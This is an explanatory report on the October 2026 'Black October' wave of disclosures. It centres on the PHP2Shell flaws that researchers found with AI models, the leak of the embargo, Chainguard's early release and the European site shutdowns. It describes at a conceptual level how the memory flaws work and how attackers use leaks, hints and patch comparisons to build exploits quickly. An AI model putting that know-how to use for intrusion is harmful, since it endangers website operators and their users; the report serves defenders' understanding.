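# Black October: the October 2026 wave of critical software vulnerability disclosures

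## What Black October refers to, and the terms needed to follow it

Black October is a popular name for October 2026, a month in which software makers and researchers disclosed critical vulnerabilities in several widely used programs and reports of break-ins rose. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not permit. The two cases that drew most of the attention involved PHP, a programming language, and GitLab, a platform where programmers store and build their code. PHP is vital to an estimated 70% of all websites, according to ABC News' *Urgent security fix issued for code* (2026). Researchers used AI models to find the PHP flaws. The extent of AI's role in the month's other flaws and attacks is still disputed.

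The main events ran as follows:

- 12 October: GitLab reportedly released the first of two fixes. On the same day n0n, a group that breaks into networks and demands payment, named its latest victims on its website. They were more than 40 port authorities and shipping companies, which n0n had reached through a firm that ran maritime IT services, as Cimpanu reported in *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies* (2026).
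- 17 October: Amazon logged an attempt to use the PHP flaws, four days before a fix existed. Amazon could not tell whether the attempt would have worked on a real system, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026).
- 20 October: The PHP Group, which publishes the language, gave notice that fixes for two critical flaws would come the next day. Word of the flaws had leaked, and the group had moved the release forward by a day, writes Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*
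- 21 October: PHP released the fixes. Government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline while their operators hurried to protect them, according to a Reuters report that Krugman quotes in *Hack Apocalypse Now* (2026).
- 21 and 22 October: More disclosures arrived in a rush. GitLab revealed a flaw with the highest possible severity score, and someone slipped a password stealer into a release of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to AI services. Both appear in Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), a machine-written French summary of the newsletter AINews.
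- 26 October: The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the PHP flaws to its catalogue of flaws under active attack and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix them. Five days earlier the agency had seen no such attacks, notes Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*.
- 29 October: News broke of a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Ma (2026), in *After the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of cyberattacks*, puts the loss at $6.3 billion, the largest crypto heist on record.
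- 30 October: The feared wave of mass website hacks through PHP had been "largely averted", wrote Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*.

### Where the name came from

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, an essay published on 30 October 2026 by Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, described the month as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models started to materialize. Lambert did not coin the name "Black October", which the essay links to a post on X by a user called DevMuzzammil. A number in the post's address encodes the time of posting, about 22:58 UTC on 21 October, which was nine hours after the time PHP had set for its release.

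DevMuzzammil's use of the phrase is the earliest with a documented time, but somebody may have used it before. On 22 October the blogger J_mili (2026) wrote in *Black October* of being "48 hours into what is being called Black October". The phrase was evidently circulating among AI people in the San Francisco area by then.

The press picked up the name within a day. Scribner's *Black October* (2026), a story about the PHP flaws for the news site Axios, appeared at 18:01 UTC on 22 October and seems to be the first use of the name by a large news outlet. AINews had used it in a headline by the following morning. On 23 October The Sentinel, a regional Indian newspaper, gave "Black October" and "Bloody October" as alternative names in *AI-Fueled ‘Black October’ Rips Through Global Cybersecurity Infrastructure* (2026).

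Journalists soon credited the name to experts. On 27 October the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* (2026), attributed it to "some cyber experts" and linked to the Axios story for support. Two days later, Lake wrote in Fortune that cybersecurity experts were using it. Some surely were by then, but the traceable early uses are a social media post, a personal blog and an AI newsletter, so the name is poor evidence that security professionals had reached a shared judgement about the month.

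Other names for the wave included "Hackpocalypse" and "the Hackening". *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) took its title from a term used at a small conference the week before, where people had applied it to something they expected in six to twelve months. By 30 October, "Black October" had become the established name, with its own Wikipedia article, which *Eternal Black October* (Foster, 2026) links to.

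### Disclosures and break-ins

"Black October" can mean either the cluster of vulnerability disclosures or a spree of break-ins. Lambert and the trade press use it for the disclosures. Lojo's *After Black October* (2026), for example, uses it for the emergency over PHP. Ma, looking back from late November, applies it to attacks on hundreds of companies and institutions, including Sony, the State Bank of India and the US Federal Election Commission. Attackers also warmed freezers in Europe and on US military bases until the food spoiled.

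People confused the two senses from the start. In a post on 22 October, J_mili referred to "several dozen cyber attacks" in two days without listing them, and by the next day Bored Panda had gone further with *AI Agent Swarms Are Hacking "Half The Internet" In "Black October" Phenomenon*. A disclosure is a public report that somebody has found a flaw, often made after months of unpublicized repair work, whereas a break-in is the use of a flaw to get into a system. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) points out that a newly disclosed flaw does not show that any attack has taken place, and that a rise in disclosures may simply mean that defenders are searching harder.

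Joshua Achiam, formerly of OpenAI, reportedly estimated that only 4 of about 16 major incidents in the news that week had happened that week, and that people had discovered the rest earlier and were now disclosing them. The figure comes second-hand through Le Fil IA, which publishes its summaries automatically, before any human has read them, so it is more useful as an illustration than as a statistic.

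The break-ins also had different causes. Heer (2026), in *Eternal Black October*, a comment on Foster's piece of the same name, says the incidents "all have different explanations" and points to a nation state for the Binance theft. Cimpanu (2026), in *Game devs are being extorted with AI game-cloning threats*, reports that the FBI has since linked that theft to North Korea. Lake lists both human error and attackers who used AI tools among the month's causes. Still, Heer thought the incidents felt more like a preview of the next several years than a coincidence.

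This report starts with the disclosures because they are publicly documented, with dates and technical details. It uses the break-ins as evidence of what attackers did and whether AI helped them.

### How a flaw gets fixed, and where attackers get in

Suppose a locksmith discovers that a common front-door lock springs open when tapped in the right place. If she tells the newspapers, burglars will learn about it the same day. So she tells only the manufacturer, and they agree to say nothing until a replacement part is ready. The manufacturer designs the part, announces it and puts it on sale. Each householder then has to hear about it, get it and fit it.

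In coordinated disclosure, security researchers report a vulnerability to the software's maintainers first and tell the public only when a fix, or patch, is ready. The agreed period of silence is called the embargo. The patch gap is the time between a patch's publication and its installation on the machines that need it.

Attackers have an opportunity at every stage of disclosure. While the researcher and the vendor are keeping a vulnerability secret, an attacker may discover it independently. Someone may also leak the details, and attackers can work out which software to study from even a hint that a patch is coming. Once the patch is released, they can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then exploit it on systems that haven't been updated.

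Old and new versions are much easier to compare in software than in locks, because the code of a program like PHP and every change to it are public. Silcock, a developer who claims no expertise in security, argues that AI agents now read such changes so fast that nobody should count on a head start over attackers. On this view, it is reasonable to assume that no exploit is circulating only until the patch is announced.

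An exploit is a working way to use a vulnerability, usually a program or a crafted request. The difference between a flaw and an exploit matters in the PHP case, where auditors had noted one of the two flaws in 2024 but it stayed unfixed, partly because nobody could see how to turn it into an exploit.

The most feared result of an exploit is remote code execution (RCE), in which an attacker runs their own program on someone else's computer over a network. Both PHP flaws let an attacker do this without logging in. However, Foster explains that code that gets in through PHP has only the limited permissions of the process that serves the website, so the attacker needs a second flaw to gain full control of the machine.

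A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is the public label for one vulnerability. The two PHP flaws, together called PHP2Shell, are CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619. A CVSS score rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker could exploit it and how bad the consequences could be. Scores of 9.0 and above are critical. Each PHP flaw scored 9.2, and the worse of the GitLab flaws scored 10.0. The score does not measure whether attacks have happened, and a flaw that scores 10.0 may never cause harm if people install the fix in time.

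That last condition can be hard to meet, because administrators have to test a patch before installing it, and sometimes they remain exposed even after they install it. The project behind Alpine Linux, a version of the Linux operating system, upgraded its GitLab server but found that the upgrade alone had not closed the flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026).

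### AI models and the warnings before October

Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers depends partly on who can use which models. A closed model is available only through its developer's service, so the developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and cut off accounts. Silcock names two models in the discovery of the PHP flaws, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and both are closed. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot supervise or recall those copies, and users can alter them to remove the model's refusals. J_mili blamed the October attacks on hackers with Chinese open-weight models, but named no case in which they had used one.

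The worry behind that accusation dates mostly from the spring. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a closed model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit software flaws. Häggström recounts in *On technological fatalism and the imminent cybersecurity disaster* (2026) that Anthropic judged it too dangerous for public release and instead gave it to selected technology and security companies. This programme, Project Glasswing, gave them a head start on patching vulnerabilities.

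In its Glasswing announcement, which Lambert quotes, Anthropic warned that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely, and that the effects on economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Open-weight models are the obvious way for them to spread, and Lambert estimates that one such model, GLM-5.3, had reached the level of Mythos before October began.

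Over the summer the warnings turned to the patch gap. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* reported that Microsoft had fixed a record 600-plus vulnerabilities in a single month, and that defenders might soon have hours to install a fix instead of days or weeks. Hido Cohen of the security firm Dream described an attacker who built a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed, then targeted government customers with it. Meanwhile, the median time companies took to patch a critical bug rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 in 2025, according to Verizon's annual report on data breaches.

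Those two figures aren't directly comparable, because one is the speed of a single quick attacker and the other is a median across many companies. A case from August is more telling because it involved GitLab itself. On 17 August, the company patched CVE-2026-19478, a critical flaw that let outsiders modify or delete public projects without logging in. This flaw was unrelated to the October ones. Attackers were using it about two days after its disclosure, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*. A company that patched at the median pace would have left its server open to attack for another six weeks.

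## How the two PHP flaws were found, and why the fix took two years

PHP runs mostly on web servers, where it assembles the pages that visitors see. The website-building systems WordPress, Drupal and Joomla run on it, as does MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. The October flaws were in the PHP engine itself, so a site could be at risk even if its own code had no mistakes, as Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues point out in *PHP2Shell* (2026). They work for Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns, and were among the people who found the flaws.

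The estimate that PHP runs about 70% of websites comes from W3Techs, which surveys the technologies websites use. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) and *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) both link to it. The percentage covers only sites whose server-side language W3Techs can identify. *phpAfterShell and Critical PHP RCE Vulnerabilities* (Bar, 2026) includes that qualification, but Wiz's headline in October was "affecting 70% of the Internet". The figure also doesn't show how many of those sites an attacker could have taken over, because the danger depended on how each server ran PHP.

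### What goes wrong in each flaw

When someone opens a page on a PHP server, a process called a worker builds the page, clears up and moves on to the next request. Both flaws come from the worker clearing up badly after a request fails partway through. Some of the failed request's data stays behind, and a later step uses it.

The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers, gives the clearest official description in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

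- **CVE-2026-109618:** A request uses up the memory that PHP allows it. If this happens at exactly the wrong moment, PHP leaves behind data that it has only half built, and later treats that data as valid. Something similar happens in an office when a clerk leaves a form half filled in and a colleague acts on it, assuming it is complete.
- **CVE-2026-109619:** A fatal error leaves PHP with a reference to memory that belonged to an earlier request. The reference is like an old cloakroom ticket. The number still leads to a peg, but somebody else's coat may be hanging there.

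The Foundation reported remote code execution on two common server set-ups. On mod_php, which runs PHP inside the Apache web server, the first flaw worked with default settings, without a login and before any of the website's own code ran. The person who reported the second flaw demonstrated it against a real application on the same set-up. On PHP-FPM, which runs PHP as a separate service beside the web server, the Foundation confirmed only the first flaw, and only through the application's code.

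The PHP team listed every installation that serves web requests as affected, though it rated the risk highest for mod_php, Barnes reported in *PHP Security Releases Fix Two Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026). The list therefore included set-ups on which nobody had shown a working exploit.

The count of two flaws depends partly on labelling, because Tzadik and colleagues describe four exploitable bugs that share two CVE identifiers. One let an outsider read a server's memory, which might hold passwords or login tokens from other people's requests. The researchers also warned that PHP contained other variants of the same problem.

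### Fourteen years or twenty-two

The flaws have been described as both 14 and 22 years old. Those ages match the releases of PHP 5.4 in 2012 and PHP 5.0 in 2004.

The evidence for 14 years is better. Tzadik and colleagues, who had studied the code and built exploits for it, traced the affected versions back to PHP 5.4. The larger number probably dates from the hours before the fix, when hardly anyone had seen the details. On 20 October CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, warned in *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026) that the flaws "could affect" every version from PHP 5 onwards. It cited a social media post as its source and noted that no technical details were public. Decipher's *Critical PHP Flaws Disclosed, Patches Out Now* (2026) then reported that the flaws were "said to affect" PHP 5, 6, 7 and 8. PHP 6 never had a final release, which suggests that the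 list was hearsay.

The oldest bug in the group is fourteen years old, since Wiz claims that each version has at least one of them. Tzadik and colleagues also wrote that the underlying flaws had been present "for decades", which Sabin repeated. This is hard to reconcile with Tzadik and colleagues' own list of versions, unless they meant the design decisions behind the bugs.

### From the 2024 audit to a working exploit

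Researchers had long known that PHP could fail dangerously when it ran out of memory. In 2004 Stefan Esser, then the best-known specialist in PHP security, found such a flaw and judged it too serious to release the exploit. Two companies later built their own private exploits. In 2020 a user reported that PHP sometimes failed to delete temporary files after running out of memory, but nobody treated the report as important. *php2shell* (2026), a history of the flaws by Calif, the security firm that first reported a working exploit, describes both episodes.

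The next sign came in 2024 from PHP's first external security audit in years. The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body, paid for the audit, the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) organised it, and the French firm Quarkslab carried it out. Loayza Meneses, Bossuat and colleagues (2025) date the first version of their report, *PHP-SRC audit*, to September 2024. In February 2025 they removed the details of security issues that still needed fixing.

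Calif writes that the auditors rediscovered the memory problem. The Foundation's account is more specific and probably more reliable, because one of its own contractors made the discovery. A core developer was fixing a different issue from Quarkslab's list when the first signs of CVE-2026-109618 appeared. The developers could imagine how an exploit might work but found no concrete way to build one.

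Earlier in 2026 the Foundation also worked with Alpha-Omega, a project that funds open-source security, to scan PHP with Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that had caused so much alarm that spring. The Foundation mentions the scan as one step in building up its tools, so it shouldn't be read as a test of whether Mythos could find these flaws.

The breakthrough came through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that offers open-source projects expert help and AI models. OpenAI founded it in June 2026 with the security firm Trail of Bits. Calif and HackerOne, which handles vulnerability reports for other organisations, joined as partners. Because maintainers were already struggling with large numbers of AI-written reports, security engineers check each finding before passing it on, according to OpenAI's launch page, *Patch the Planet*. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports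 that the programme found hundreds of bugs and produced 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects in its first week.

Calif began its audit of PHP on 30 July. Its researchers didn't expect to find anything critical, because they believed "everyone and every lab" had already gone over PHP with AI. But they knew Esser's work and based their questions on it. By about 1 August they had the first piece of the memory flaw and could combine it with others into an exploit against WordPress. They then found two better versions, which gave them reliable exploits on mod_php and PHP-FPM.

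On 11 August a Calif researcher, whom the Foundation names as Ryan A, reported the flaw to PHP. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day. Wiz sent further ways to attack it on 24 August, and OpenAI sent more on 18 September.

The Foundation calls OpenAI's report independent of Calif's. But Calif was working in OpenAI's programme with OpenAI's model, so the matching dates are weaker evidence of separate discovery than they look. Wiz is a better example of separate discovery, since OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* announcement of 21 October credits Calif with identifying one critical flaw and Wiz with discovering both on its own.

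### The models the finders used

In the same announcement, OpenAI says that Calif used the model GPT-5.6 Sol. *PHP rushes out emergency patches for two critical bugs AI found first* (Constantin, 2026), a second-hand source, lists GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Wiz Atlas as the tools Wiz used.

Reports differ on whether Calif needed special access. Krazit describes Patch the Planet as a way for projects to access OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity models. But Constantin reports that Calif told readers it had used only generally available models and no special tools. Calif is in the best position to know, and if it is right, other paying customers could have used the same model in August. They might still have met refusals that an approved security firm would not, and they would have needed to know where to look.

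OpenAI's restricted models may not have been far ahead of its ordinary ones. At launch, the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities. The ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, SecurityWeek reported. The comparison is only suggestive, because Calif used neither model and reproducing a known flaw is easier than finding a new one.

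### Why the fix stalled

The fix took so long partly because nobody had shown that the memory flaw was dangerous until Calif's report. The developers put issues with a clear impact first, which was a defensible choice for a small team. Michael Leland of the security company Island told Sabin that defenders have always relied on the gap between "vulnerable" and "exploitable" to give them more time.

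The repair was also hard to design. Nearly every request depends on PHP's memory management and error handling, so a change there can easily break something else. The security team developed several competing fixes, each with a different cost:

- Some would have stopped existing PHP programs from working.
- Some risked giving attackers a new way to knock servers offline.
- Others would have required changes to many third-party extensions, the add-ons that outside developers maintain. Coordinating all of those developers seemed impossible.

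The team made decisions by consensus and struggled to agree on which drawbacks to accept. Its members feared shipping the wrong fix. The few developers who knew the engine well enough to do the work had many other duties. As a result, work stopped and restarted repeatedly over months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames both the way the team made decisions and its lack of resources.

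From 11 August, immediately after Calif's report, the fix was the top priority for everyone at the Foundation who worked on security. Several people worked on it full time, eventually through weekends and around the clock. Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped with research and technical support. The release still took another 71 days. OpenAI attributed the delay to the major changes the fix required in the PHP engine, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*.

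Ten weeks of such effort suggests that the engineering was difficult, and a few part-time developers would have needed much longer. But ten weeks is a small part of two years, and most of the delay seems to have come from indecision and a shortage of people, as the Foundation says.

On 19 November PHP released fixes for 17 more vulnerabilities, seven of them critical. One of the seven existed because the October fix for CVE-2026-109619 was incomplete, as *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) also reports. Another, which its finders called phpAfterShell, again involved data that PHP left half written when interrupted. Bar knew of no attacks on the new flaws at the time, and noted that most of the critical ones threatened only servers with unusual set-ups. Still, the new flaws lend some support to the team's earlier fear of shipping the wrong fix.

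### A flood of reports, and the reforms

PHP's security team is a small group of volunteers and Foundation-funded developers. According to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), the team published 15 CVEs between 1 July and mid-October 2026 and closed 106 other reports, about one a day and seven for every CVE. Some of the closed reports repeated earlier ones, some described behaviour that PHP does not count as a vulnerability, and others described problems the team could not reproduce. The team still had a backlog a week before the PHP2Shell release.

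Daubois, who is on the team, says that AI tools have made reports much less work to write over the past year. The effort needed to check them has not fallen as much. When somebody submits raw model output about a crash that never recurs, ruling it out takes as long as confirming a real bug. The surge in reports can explain only the later part of the delay, however, because work on the memory flaw had begun in 2024.

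The team now uses AI to keep up. OpenAI gave it access to Daybreak Red, the most restricted tier of a programme for approved defenders. The model helps the team check whether a reported flaw has the claimed impact and spot reports that describe the same root cause in different ways. People still set the severity of each flaw, write or review every patch, and try to reproduce a problem before replying to whoever reported it.

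Several of the reforms were under way before Calif found anything. In May 2026 the Foundation used a grant from Alpha-Omega to set up an Ecosystem Security Team under Volker Dusch, to work alongside the PHP security team. Daubois joined the Foundation in July to help handle reports. In September the developer Daniel Scherzer took a short-term post to do "hardening" work, which means fixing weaknesses that fall short of being vulnerabilities. Barron (2026) argues in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* that this work should also prevent some future reports.

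The security team has also started to change its rules so that a majority can decide and members are encouraged to compromise. This addresses the cause of the stall most directly, and majority voting would have required no funding in 2024. The Foundation puts more weight on money, and argues that without its funding several people could never have worked on the fix full time. That is plausible, though the Foundation was also appealing for sponsors.

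### What AI added

A user described a symptom of the memory flaw in 2020, and a PHP developer recognized the underlying problem in 2024, so some of the coverage gave AI too much credit for finding it. Constantin's headline referred to "two critical bugs AI found first", and Sabin wrote that AI could uncover flaws that humans had "missed for decades". AI may have been the first to find the second flaw, because the Foundation traces only the memory flaw back to 2024.

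The developers lacked proof that an attacker could use the memory flaw. Calif's researchers, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, produced that proof 12 days after they started, and it made the fix urgent.

It is harder to say how much the model contributed. Tzadik and colleagues think it contributed a great deal. They write that the exploit needed a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve", and that AI models made the work practical. Calif gave the model less credit, saying that knowing PHP's history had mattered more and that no model could yet find "all bugs" from simple prompts.

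Each company has an interest in its own version. Wiz belongs to Google, which sells AI models, while Calif sells human expertise. The history gives some support to both. People exploited a similar PHP flaw in 2004 without AI, so humans could in principle have done the same here. But the developers who suspected the 2026 flaw had found no way to exploit it, although they knew the engine better than almost anyone. They were also busy with other work, whereas Calif had a dedicated audit, Esser's research to build on and a model. Separating these causes would require repeating the audit without the model, which nobody has tried.

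The evidence on speed is more direct. Wiz's researchers say that in their own work, they could use AI to develop working exploits and adapt them to several applications in hours. An attacker who learned enough about the flaws might be able to do the same. Krazit reports that the companies therefore tried to keep the flaws secret until the fix was ready, and nearly succeeded.

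## How the PHP disclosure leaked and what site operators did

By mid-October 2026, PHP's developers had nearly finished their fix and planned to publish it on Thursday 22 October. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, said close to 100 vendors were preparing for that date under embargo (Barnes, 2026, *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*). Many website owners get PHP from a hosting company or a Linux distributor, so those suppliers needed time to prepare their own versions of the fix.

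Governments became involved late. The White House says it learned of the flaws on Friday 16 October, according to AsiaOne's *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. By then the flaws had been kept secret for more than two months, since Calif's report of 11 August, and they stayed secret for four more days.

### The leak, hour by hour

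All times below are in UTC, which was two hours behind Amsterdam and Brussels that week. The entries for 16 and 17 October follow the account of Dan Lorenc, chief executive of Chainguard, a security company that distributes ready-built versions of open-source software.

- **16 October:** One of the researchers who had found the flaws told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard found the same problem itself that night.
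- **17 October:** Chainguard received the full details and helped to test the fixes.
- **20 October, about 15:00:** The two CVE numbers began to circulate on forums and social media.
- **20 October, 19:33:** PHP gave public notice that it would release fixes the next day.
- **20 October, about 20:00:** Calif published a video of its exploit at work, then deleted it.
- **21 October, 07:41:** Chainguard published versions of PHP that contained the fix.
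- **21 October, 14:00:** PHP made its official release, with a fixed version for each of the four series from 8.2 to 8.5.

Lorenc dates the first leaks to Monday 19 October, a day earlier than the Foundation does. The best-documented leak is a post of 20 October on Hacker News, a discussion forum for programmers. Its author wrote that two PHP flaws with a severity score of 10.0 would become public on 22 October, but offered "no evidence beyond 'source: trust me, bro'". Khandelwal (2026) describes the post in *PHP2Shell: Two Unpatched Critical PHP RCE Flaws*, an article for The Hacker News, a news site unconnected to the forum.

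The anonymous rumour gave the right date but the wrong severity score, since PHP rated both flaws 9.2. Constantin (2026) adds in *A structural failure* that no technical details leaked at this stage. Readers had only the rumour until the security company watchTowr wrote on X that the leaked information was real and under embargo.

A forum user called petecooper later apologised for posting the CVE numbers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, petecooper had wanted to alert people who follow PHP's regular four-week release cycle, and had heard from a contact that there was no embargo. Other people were leaking too, so petecooper was not solely to blame. The apology suggests that somebody who knew the CVE numbers either did not know about the embargo or did not mention it.

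PHP responded by moving the release a day earlier. It did not release at once because distributors were still packaging the fix, and many users would have had no easy way to install it. PHP said in its notice that it might release even earlier if details became public or there was evidence of attacks.

### Calif's video

That option came up within half an hour, when Calif published its video. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, quotes the Foundation as saying Calif "mistakenly published" it. The video showed Calif's exploit working against several targets and revealed more about the flaws. Copies kept spreading after Calif deleted the original, and the Foundation says they "accelerated development" of other people's exploits.

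Calif took the video down, which is consistent with the Foundation's view that publishing it was a mistake, but Greig quotes no explanation from the company.

The harm is hard to measure. The Foundation saw several attempted exploits circulate that evening but had found none that worked by the time of the release. The video may have helped people working in private, whose progress the Foundation could not see. It also arguably met PHP's own condition for releasing early, because it made some details public, but PHP kept to 14:00. Adermann says the team reviewed the embargo repeatedly as new information came in.

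### Chainguard's early release

Chainguard released its fixed builds six hours and 19 minutes before PHP did. The Foundation accused Chainguard of having "disregarded weeks of work by many parties toward a coordinated disclosure". Chainguard did not answer Greig's request for comment on 21 October, but Lorenc replied on LinkedIn the next day. He apologised for the extra stress his decision had caused PHP's maintainers but defended the decision. Adermann, who says he wrote the Foundation's statement, answered under the post.

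| Point in dispute | The Foundation and Adermann | Lorenc |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks before the release | People were probing and trying to exploit the flaws, but nobody had confirmed a working exploit. | By Tuesday night several security vendors in the disclosure group had confirmed seeing exploits in the wild. |
| Warning to others | Chainguard acted without any communication with the PHP team. | He notified the group immediately after deciding. |
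| Grounds for going early | The team kept the embargo under review and did not end it. | Disclosure guidelines allow an early release once there is evidence of exploitation. |
| Effect of the builds | Attackers could study the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting. | Anyone could use the builds, including people who were not Chainguard customers. |

The two accounts of the warning may be compatible. Lorenc could have told the wider disclosure group without contacting the PHP team directly, and Barnes notes that neither man says who heard the warning or when.

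The dispute over attacks is mostly about what counts as exploitation. Adermann means working exploits, whereas Lorenc may have counted attempts. Amazon's observations fit both descriptions. It logged an inconclusive attempt against a decoy server on 17 October and more attempts from several sources on 21 October, before the embargo ended.

Barnes sides with the Foundation, arguing that no embargo could survive if probing were enough to end it, because somebody is always probing. His argument is good for ordinary internet scanning but weaker for attempts aimed at a supposedly secret flaw, which would suggest that the secret was out. By Tuesday night, though, the CVE numbers and the video had been online for hours, so curious people could have been making crude attempts without knowing how the flaws worked.

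The practical effect of the early builds is also uncertain. They protected anyone who installed them that morning, but they also gave attackers a fixed version to compare with the old one. That version was in machine-readable binary form, which is harder for people to read than source code. Any advantage from the early builds lasted about six hours, until PHP published the source code.

Barnes thinks the burden fell on the wrong people. Nearly 100 vendors had held back so that nobody would be exposed, and the distributors among them then had to hurry. He also notes that the official release was only hours away, which limits what Chainguard's users gained.

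### When a hint is enough

Lorenc says that his decision to go early was also influenced by how easy it was to find the flaw and build an exploit. This reason matters more for future embargoes than the dispute over six hours. On 16 October Chainguard knew only that something was coming in PHP. It searched that night with its own tools and a frontier AI model, and found the same issue. When the full details arrived the next day, it confirmed that some of its findings matched the original report.

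If he is right, embargoes need to protect the knowledge that a serious flaw exists, as well as its details. People under embargo have normally worried more about the details. But searchers who know that a serious flaw exists know where to spend their effort and have a reason to continue after the first few failures. Chainguard had this advantage over Calif, which had expected to find nothing critical.

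By the evening of 20 October, anyone could read that PHP had two flaws, that both allowed remote code execution, and that they reportedly affected versions from PHP 5 onwards. Readers had about eighteen and a half hours between PHP's notice and its release to search for the flaws. Chainguard, which had a weaker hint, says its search took one night.

There are reasons to be cautious about Lorenc's story. He told it while defending a decision that had angered much of the PHP community, and an easy discovery makes that decision look better. Chainguard is also a specialist company that already had its own tools for this kind of search. A less experienced attacker with the same model might have found nothing, or a dozen apparent flaws without knowing which were real. The Foundation had found no working exploit in circulation by 14:00 on the 21st, which suggests that most people who acted on the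 hint did not produce one in time, even with the video.

Even one success in a night is worrying, because an attacker has no reason to announce it. Lorenc calls this "the new normal for the industry" and says that Chainguard works through hundreds of similar disclosures every day. Most of those are presumably much less serious than PHP2Shell. The safest assumption for anyone running an embargo is that attackers will start looking for the vulnerability as soon as the product's name leaks.

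This also makes large embargo groups riskier. Every supplier in the group can prepare its customers, but each one might also leak the product's name. In the PHP case, one of the original researchers gave Chainguard the first hint before the company had the full details, a small indiscretion by older standards.

### What the authorities advised

CERT-EU told organisations to take a site offline if they could not patch it in time. Agencies elsewhere gave similar advice. In a post on X, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, asked website owners to check whether they used PHP and to prepare to install the fix.

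Before the release, PHP had published no workaround. Khandelwal collected the available advice, mostly from the security company Huntress:

- Find every copy of PHP, including those inside other products such as the control panels that hosting companies use.
- Be ready to update at 14:00 UTC, and start with the machines that face the internet.
- Upgrade versions that no longer receive fixes. If that takes too long, disconnect the machine or put it behind a private network or a filter that blocks malicious traffic.

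Many organisations employ nobody who writes PHP but run it inside software they have bought. MoveTheNeedle.news' *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned them to check appliances and services that bundle PHP. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that on the day of the release, operators were still working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fixed package and how to tell that it had installed.

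Old versions were the bigger problem because PHP issued fixes only for versions 8.2 to 8.5. The company Mallory counted about 884,000 internet-facing machines that reported version 8.1 or older, or 59% of those that reported any version. Censys, another company that scans the internet, found a similar share, with 1.5 million of 2.6 million machines running a version that PHP had not fixed.

These counts don't show how many machines were open to attack. They rely on the version each server reports, and many servers report none. Some Linux distributors and hosting companies also add security fixes to old versions without changing the main version number. Cisco Talos, a security research group, estimated that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch.

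Size and money also affected how site operators could respond. Automattic, which operates WordPress.com, said that the sites it hosts and Tumblr were safe. People who run small sites on shared hosting have fewer technical resources and often depend on their hosting company to update PHP.

### Who went offline

Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. Many closed before the fix was released. *Government websites taken offline over hacking vulnerabilities* (Gore-Langton, 2026) listed several Dutch closures at 11:13 UTC, almost three hours before the release. Information on closures in other European countries comes mainly from *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws* (Stanciuc, 2026).

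| Country | What operators took offline | What officials said about attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | DigiD, the login system for public services; government portals; the parliament's website; the national cyber agency's own site; the Port of Rotterdam; numerous hospitals | The cyber agency described its own closure as a precaution. |
| Belgium | Foreign ministry and Flemish government websites | The ministry acted after reports of attacks, but the national cyber centre had recorded none on Belgian sites. |
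| Germany | Several sites run by the federal IT provider | The digital ministry called this purely preventive and knew of no incidents. |
| France | Websites of local prefectures | The interior ministry was waiting for the patch. |
| Finland | The government's public web services | The state IT centre had found no sign of a breach. |
| Denmark | Several municipal services, including the national platform for communication with schools | Kombit, the municipal IT company, took the services down. |

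Private organisations also took sites offline. The Brussels Times' *Major websites go offline as critical PHP vulnerability triggers security fears* (2026) lists the Belgian school platform Smartschool, several media websites and a hospital in Antwerp. Notices on the sites described the outages as maintenance and did not mention PHP.

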